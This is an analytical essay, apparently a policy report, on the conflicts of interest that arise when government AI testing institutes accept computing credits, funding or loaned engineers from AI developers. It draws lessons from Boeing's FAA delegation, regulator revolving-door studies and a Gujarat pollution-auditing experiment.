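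Relying on a company for access can distort a study even when the academics are careful. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the research that Meta and outside academics did on the 2020 US election. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval. During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the journal's reviewers didn't know about, so the academics were studying a cleaner platform than usual. In an earlier project, the data Meta supplied omitted nearly half of the users whose political leanings it had identified. There is no indication that Meta left them out on purpose.

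A developer could do something similar by giving AISI a more cautious version of a model than its customers will get. AISI can check for this by testing the public version later, unless only selected American organizations may use the model, as with Mythos 5.1. The academics had no such check because they couldn't repeat an election. This problem comes from access, so donated credits would add little to it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want academics to cut all ties with the industry, partly because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't get otherwise.

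### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs and lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work. The law, available on govinfo, allows it to delegate examination, testing and inspection to a "qualified private person" under its supervision. Under the current program, the FAA can authorize a whole company. An aircraft manufacturer may then approve changes to its own designs while a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees it, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The FAA says it delegates because it doesn't have the resources to keep up with a growing industry, a problem that would be familiar at CAISSI.

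The FAA's delegates at Boeing, called authorized representatives, remain Boeing employees. They check whether a design meets the FAA's requirements and are supposed to represent the FAA's interests in doing so.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A single faulty sensor could cause their flight-control software to push the nose down. The most detailed inquiry was the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Committee staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews over 18 months.

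In several cases, Boeing's representatives failed to tell the FAA about information that could have made the plane safer, according to AirInsight. In some instances, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough, Business Jet Traveler reports.

FAA managers also overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Transportation Committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. It also blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes.

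Democratic staff wrote the House report, and other investigators judged the system less harshly. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA should keep delegating work to manufacturers. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had followed the rules, which the House staff took as proof that the rules were inadequate. Even the House staff acknowledged that aviation safety had improved greatly over the previous two decades, when delegation was already in use. Congress kept the system, and since January 2022 a law (available on govinfo) has set rules for approving the company employees who take part.

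The disaster shows how divided loyalty can work in practice, though a single case can't show how often delegation fails or whether the FAA would have caught the flaw with its own staff. An OpenAI engineer helping AISI might notice that a safeguard fails under certain conditions and tell only colleagues at OpenAI, expecting them to deal with it. AISI's report would then leave out a flaw that someone on the test had already seen.

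That engineer would probably have stayed at OpenAI, which is the closest match for Boeing's representatives. A British secondee would work in AISI's offices under AISI's managers, and would find it more natural to report a problem there first, but would still have a career to return to, as Boeing's employees did. The stakes also differ, because Boeing's representatives could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, whereas nobody at AISI or CAISI can approve a model for release.

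The managers who overruled the FAA's experts were not on loan. An agency can defer to a company even when it pays all its own staff, so banning loaned staff would not have addressed that part of the problem.

### Officials with an eye on their next job

Studies of people who move between government and industry have conflicting results. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked at US patent examiners, some of whom later join law firms that file patent applications. They found that examiners who made this move had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and had also been more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less.

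Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. Their 2015 study followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured the lawyers' toughness by factors such as the damages recovered and whether the company's chief executive was a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher, on average, than their colleagues. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

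Both results make sense if officials do whatever will impress a future employer. A law firm that files patent applications may like an examiner who grants them, while a firm that defends companies in court wants someone who knows how to win, which a lawyer can show by winning for the SEC. Leniency would also be easier to spot at the SEC, where lawyers work on public cases against well-paid opponents, than at the patent office, where examiners handle a stream of routine applications that few outsiders read.

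Neither study proves that the hope of a job changed anyone's decisions. A firm might hire an examiner it already got on with, or a lawyer's talent might explain both the hard cases won and the good job offers. The studies also leave out any official who went easy on a company in the hope of a job but never got one.

Some of AISI's work looks more like the SEC's. Developers employ people to attack their own models, so a researcher who finds a striking flaw in a new model demonstrates skills that developers hire for. Ambition could make that researcher tougher. Other decisions, such as whether to spend another week on a suspicious result or accept the developer's explanation, are closer to a patent examiner's. Few people outside the institute would ever know about them, and developers might prefer to hire a tester who had been obliging.

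Neither study covered staff on loan. A permanent official has to impress a future employer, either by being tough or by being friendly, but a loaned engineer already has the job. The engineer may instead need to stay on good terms with the company, and a harsh report on its newest model would make returning awkward.

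## Safeguards for testers that accept help

Some people, including Von Knebel, would let government testers accept company help on conditions meant to stop the donor from choosing the tests, softening the findings or learning the tester's methods. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and more technical experts in government, but they don't call for an end to contact with industry.

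Private evaluators have written some of the clearest rules, and they disagree about which help is safe. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR puts independence first, although it has to compete with developers for staff.

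Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evaluator Apollo Research generally charges a market rate for its work and refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also won't accept pay that depends on the result.

Free tokens are harder to value than a contract, which has a price and an end date, and they can become part of an organization's daily work. But a firm that depends on contracts for income has to keep winning new ones. AISI is closer to METR than to such a firm, because taxpayers fund its budget and developers supply access to models.

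### Protecting the testing agenda

The simplest safeguard is to refuse help that is earmarked for particular tests. If Amazon offered AISI credits for hacking tests only, AISI would either ask for credits it could use to test for any risk or decline the offer. This stops the donor from dictating what AISI tests, but unrestricted credits would still make some tests cheaper than others.

A tester can also publish its agenda before it discusses any gift. AISI might announce in January how much staff time it will spend on hacking, biological weapons and emotional dependence, then explain any large change at the end of the year. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which risks or opportunities it covers. If AISI did this for every test, outsiders could see whether its reasons had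 changed after a gift.

A very detailed plan would help developers prepare for the tests, so AISI would have to keep the tasks themselves private. AISI would also need the flexibility to respond to a surprising new model. Publishing a plan gives no protection if the staff who wrote it were already thinking about what a donor might like.

The timing of OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project gave some protection of this kind. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that can win funding in the current round. Experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals before OpenAI announced the grant, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the company's promise. The next round will be different because applicants and AISI's staff will know from the start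 that OpenAI is a backer. AISI may also hope that OpenAI will give again.

### Pooling gifts and capping each donor's share

A tester that gets all its help from one company will struggle if that company leaves. Having several donors lets it risk displeasing one of them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post about private evaluators, proposes that no single funder should be essential to any evaluator and that AI companies should hold no board seats.

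*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a shared fund for private assessors. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could reward a friendly assessor with another contract. Assessors would rotate to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

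Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. They would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the first members and provide the first money. That would be quick but would give the companies a lot of influence over the fund's original rules. The cancelled alcohol trial is a warning, since the alcohol companies' money went through a separate foundation after they had already discussed the study with officials.

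The Alignment Project already has a mix of funders, with OpenAI providing about a fifth of the total. A 15% cap on any one company's share would have forced AISI to take less from OpenAI or raise more from others.

Pools and caps work against pressure from one donor but do little about interests that all the donors share. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, but all three might prefer short tests to long ones.

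### Keeping test questions from the donor

A developer couldn't read AISI's questions if AISI ran the closed model on its own computers, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that evaluators almost never receive the weights needed to do this. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

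In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a team of thirty led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that has also worked with CAISI, presents a possible way to test a model without showing the tester its weights or the developer the questions. The developer's model runs on the tester's questions inside a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts the memory, and software rules control what each side can learn.

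The team used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One run used private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Another, in partnership with Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, used private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family, though, and asking it a list of questions is much simpler than watching a large model spend several hours trying to break into a network. The tester must also trust the hardware and the people who checked the software. A donor that owns the machines could still see how long they had been running.

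*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks on protected hardware so that others can verify the results. NIST has launched a program in which developers voluntarily submit models for tests on data they could not have used in training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the data hidden prevents developers from training their models to pass, but the tester needs new data once the questions leak.

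### The right to publish

A gift agreement should let the tester publish without the donor's consent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, covers this in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and wording of its public reports. It also says it discloses whether a company paid for the work and never accepts money that depends on the findings.

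A developer can read SecureBio's report before publication and point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove a result because it looks bad. If SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission affects the conclusions. It also tells them if it had too little access to judge the model properly.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the forum for similar minimum terms, including full editorial control and no significant commercial ties to the developer. METR also helped develop AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. The evaluators who follow the standard also wrote it, so an outsider still has to check whether they comply. AISI could put the same terms into a contract with a donor, and a court could enforce them.

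In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work.

The right to publish also protects a tester less if the donor can cancel the credits right after a report comes out. A tester should therefore ask for a fixed term that the donor can't cut short. Neither protection would have helped CAISSI in June, when the White House stopped its reports.

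### Recusal, share sales and waiting periods

Ian Hogarth's agreement with the British government shows how a tester can handle one person's financial interests. The agreement took effect on June 14, 2023, soon after he became chair of what is now AISI. The register *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which DSIT updated in February 2025, sets out the terms.

Officials found that Hogarth's investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the new body's scope. He sold his shares in the first three companies and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, although officials did not consider it within scope. He received only what each stake he sold was worth in June 2023, even if its value had risen by the time of the sale, so he could not profit from anything he did as chair to raise a company's value.

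Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep non-public information from his outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but recused himself from its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope. The agreement exempts passive minority holdings through a shared fund. It is a strong agreement, and outsiders can judge it because it was published, but it can't change what Hogarth, as an early investor in Anthropic, thinks of the people there.

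Selling shares would be harder for a loaned engineer, because nobody can sell stock that has not yet vested.

Recusal held up less well in the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. ARIA does not test models for the government. In summer 2026 Clifford decided to take a job at Anthropic while remaining ARIA's chair.

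Officials learned of this on July 31 and agreed on safeguards in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and further measures would prevent the company from gaining from what he learned at ARIA. The job became public on September 2.

Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest and asked how officials had assessed it, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve.

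Clifford decided to resign on September 6, writing that he did not want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) remarked in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days, apparently counting from the announcement. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

McDonald let Clifford stay as chair until November 6 to allow an orderly handover. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the government every two weeks on its use of the safeguards. These rules were sensible for two months, but over several years the partnership ban would have prevented ARIA, a research funder, from working with a leading AI company because of Clifford's other job.

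The Clifford case suggests that recusal won't satisfy the public when a senior person's conflict covers much of the organization's work. An engineer on loan to AISI would have the same problem on a smaller scale. The case is poor evidence that recusal fails to stop misconduct, because Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing information.

A tester could require departing staff to wait six months before joining a developer, by which time some of what they know would be out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such waiting periods restrict careers and may make recruitment harder. It also argues that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, and that disclosing and managing conflicts matters more.

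A loaned engineer can't wait six months before returning to the company, because returning is part of the arrangement. The company could instead promise not to have the engineer prepare its models for government tests, but AISI would have little way of knowing whether it kept that promise.

### The Gujarat auditing experiment

The best experimental evidence on safeguards comes from polluting factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution each year.

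The system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and nobody checked the work very closely. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements.

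The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. For two years, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
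- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The old system's auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of factories, but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

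Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

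Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some weaker evidence about the parts:

| Change | Evidence for a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Payment from a central pool | None |
| Higher fee | Extra income alone doesn't explain it, because the same audit firms reported less honestly at factories under the old system |
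| Repeat readings | Tentative: auditors at old-system factories became more accurate after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients |
| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations when bonuses began |

The jump in reported pollution is good evidence that bonuses helped, but something else could have changed that year. The safeguards also depend on each other. A central pool would do little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

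For AI testing, the experiment supports a whole system of independent assignment, pay and checking more than it supports a pool alone. It applies most closely to private auditors, including those that companies are hiring under the White House accord. Developers don't choose or pay AISI, so it already has part of the protection that Gujarat's auditors lacked.

AISI could still copy the repeat visits by having another team rerun a random fifth of its tests. That team would need access to the same version of the model, which the developer might have changed or withdrawn. It would also struggle to check judgments, such as whether a safeguard is "strong", because they are harder to measure than chimney smoke.

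The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. Honest reports therefore had consequences. AISI can't punish a developer, so more accurate reports might not improve safety as much.

### Registers and outside reviewers

A public register would show who gave what to a tester. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting on AI evaluations. It covers conflicts of interest, how the evaluator was paid, and how much computing power, time and money the evaluator had. A government register could add each gift's conditions and end date, and the names of companies that lent staff.

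Epoch AI's *Support us* shows that an AI research group can disclose some of its industry support. It lists organizations that have commissioned Epoch's work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. A similar list for AISI would also have to cover waived token charges, because these could be the largest gifts it receives.

Disclosure mainly helps people who already have a reason to look. A reader who sees that Google gave AISI $5 million learns that a conflict of interest may exist, but not how much to discount AISI's report on Gemini. An outside reviewer with access to the private test plans, drafts and correspondence with the donor could investigate further.

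A reviewer with the right skills and no ties to AISI or the developers would be hard to find. METR has the skills, but AISI helps fund it and works with it. Another country's tester would depend on the same developers. A parliamentary committee or public auditor would be more independent, though it would probably have to hire technical experts.

### An offer of $5 million and two engineers

Suppose a developer that also runs a cloud service offers CAISSI $5 million in credits and two engineers for a year. It wants the credits to pay for hacking tests.

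CAISSI first has to value the offer. If it normally gets a 25% discount on computing, the credits would save it up to $3.75 million. The engineers would save it another $700,000, at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a post. The offer is therefore worth up to $4.45 million, nearly half of CAISSI's annual appropriation.

CAISSI then asks the developer to drop the earmark. Suppose CAISSI had planned to spend $1 million in cash on computing that year. The credits can cover that bill, freeing the cash for ten volunteer studies at $100,000 each. The remaining credits, worth about $3.7 million at list price, can still buy only computing, so removing the earmark has made only part of the gift flexible.

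To reduce its dependence on one company, CAISSI could look for three more donors and ask Congress to match their gifts.

| Source of the pool | Total | Each company's share | All companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $5 million | 100% | 100% |
| Four equal donors | $20 million | 25% | 100% |
| Four equal donors and equal public money | $40 million | 12.5% | 50% |

In the last case, CAISSI would lose an eighth of the pool if one donor left. But the match would cost taxpayers $20 million, twice the current appropriation. If CAISSI put its entire $10 million into the pool instead, each company's share would be 16.7%, which would still break a 15% cap. Credits are also hard to pool because each company's would probably work on a different service, so CAISSI couldn't use one company's credits to replace another's.

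Before signing, CAISSI publishes its plan for the year. If it planned to spend 40% of its staff time on hacking but spends 60%, it has to explain why.

CAISSI uses the donated computing credits to build tools and test open-weight models. It runs its most sensitive questions on the donor's machines only if it can do so in a protected environment. The contract lets CAISSI publish without the donor's consent and prevents the donor from canceling the credits for 12 months. The donor will still know roughly how much computing CAISSI used, and CAISSI will have to decide what to do after the 12 months end.

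CAISSI would probably do better to take the credits and decline the engineers. Recusal would probably limit the engineers to building general tools, and they would take their knowledge of CAISSI's methods back to the company. For the same $700,000, or 7% of its appropriation, CAISSI could pay for two permanent posts if it could find good people at government salaries.

CAISSI would also set aside money for another team to repeat some of the tests. If the credits paid for 20 small tests at $20,000 each, repeating a fifth of them would cost $80,000. Repeating one of the large tests would cost $2 million. CAISSI shouldn't use the donor's credits for these repeats, so it might have to leave the most expensive results unchecked.

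Finally, CAISSI would list the gift in a public register and let an outside reviewer see the contract. The developer might withdraw its offer over these conditions, perhaps because it wanted influence or because its lawyers dislike open-ended contracts. Either way, CAISSI would learn that the developer won't accept the conditions before it came to rely on the credits.

### Signs of capture that outsiders could check

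After a tester accepts help, outsiders could look for changes in how it treats the donor. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's models get lighter tests | Days and attempts spent on each developer's models | The donor released only minor updates |
| Testing shifts toward what the gift pays for | The published plan and the completed tests | A new danger appeared |
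| Critical reports come out late | The dates when testing ended and the report appeared | The developer needed time to fix a flaw |
| Summaries sound kinder than the results | Ratings from readers who don't know whose model it is | The numbers leave out important context |
| Other teams find flaws the tester missed | Independent tests of the same released model | The other teams had more time or newer tools |
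| Many staff leave to join the donor | Moves to the donor and to other developers | The donor is hiring more people |

A single sign of capture would prove little, partly because testers examine so few models. Suppose AISI tests six models from a donor and six from other companies, and reports serious flaws in three of the donor's models and five of the others. A gap at least that large in the donor's favor would occur by chance about 27% of the time if the eight flawed models were equally likely to come from either group. Outsiders would need several years of results, and models and testing methods would change a great deal in that time.

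Outside reviewers would also need records that neither AISI nor CAISSI publishes. Even complete records would not show tests that staff never proposed because they expected the donor to dislike them. Reviewers might learn about those only by interviewing staff in private.
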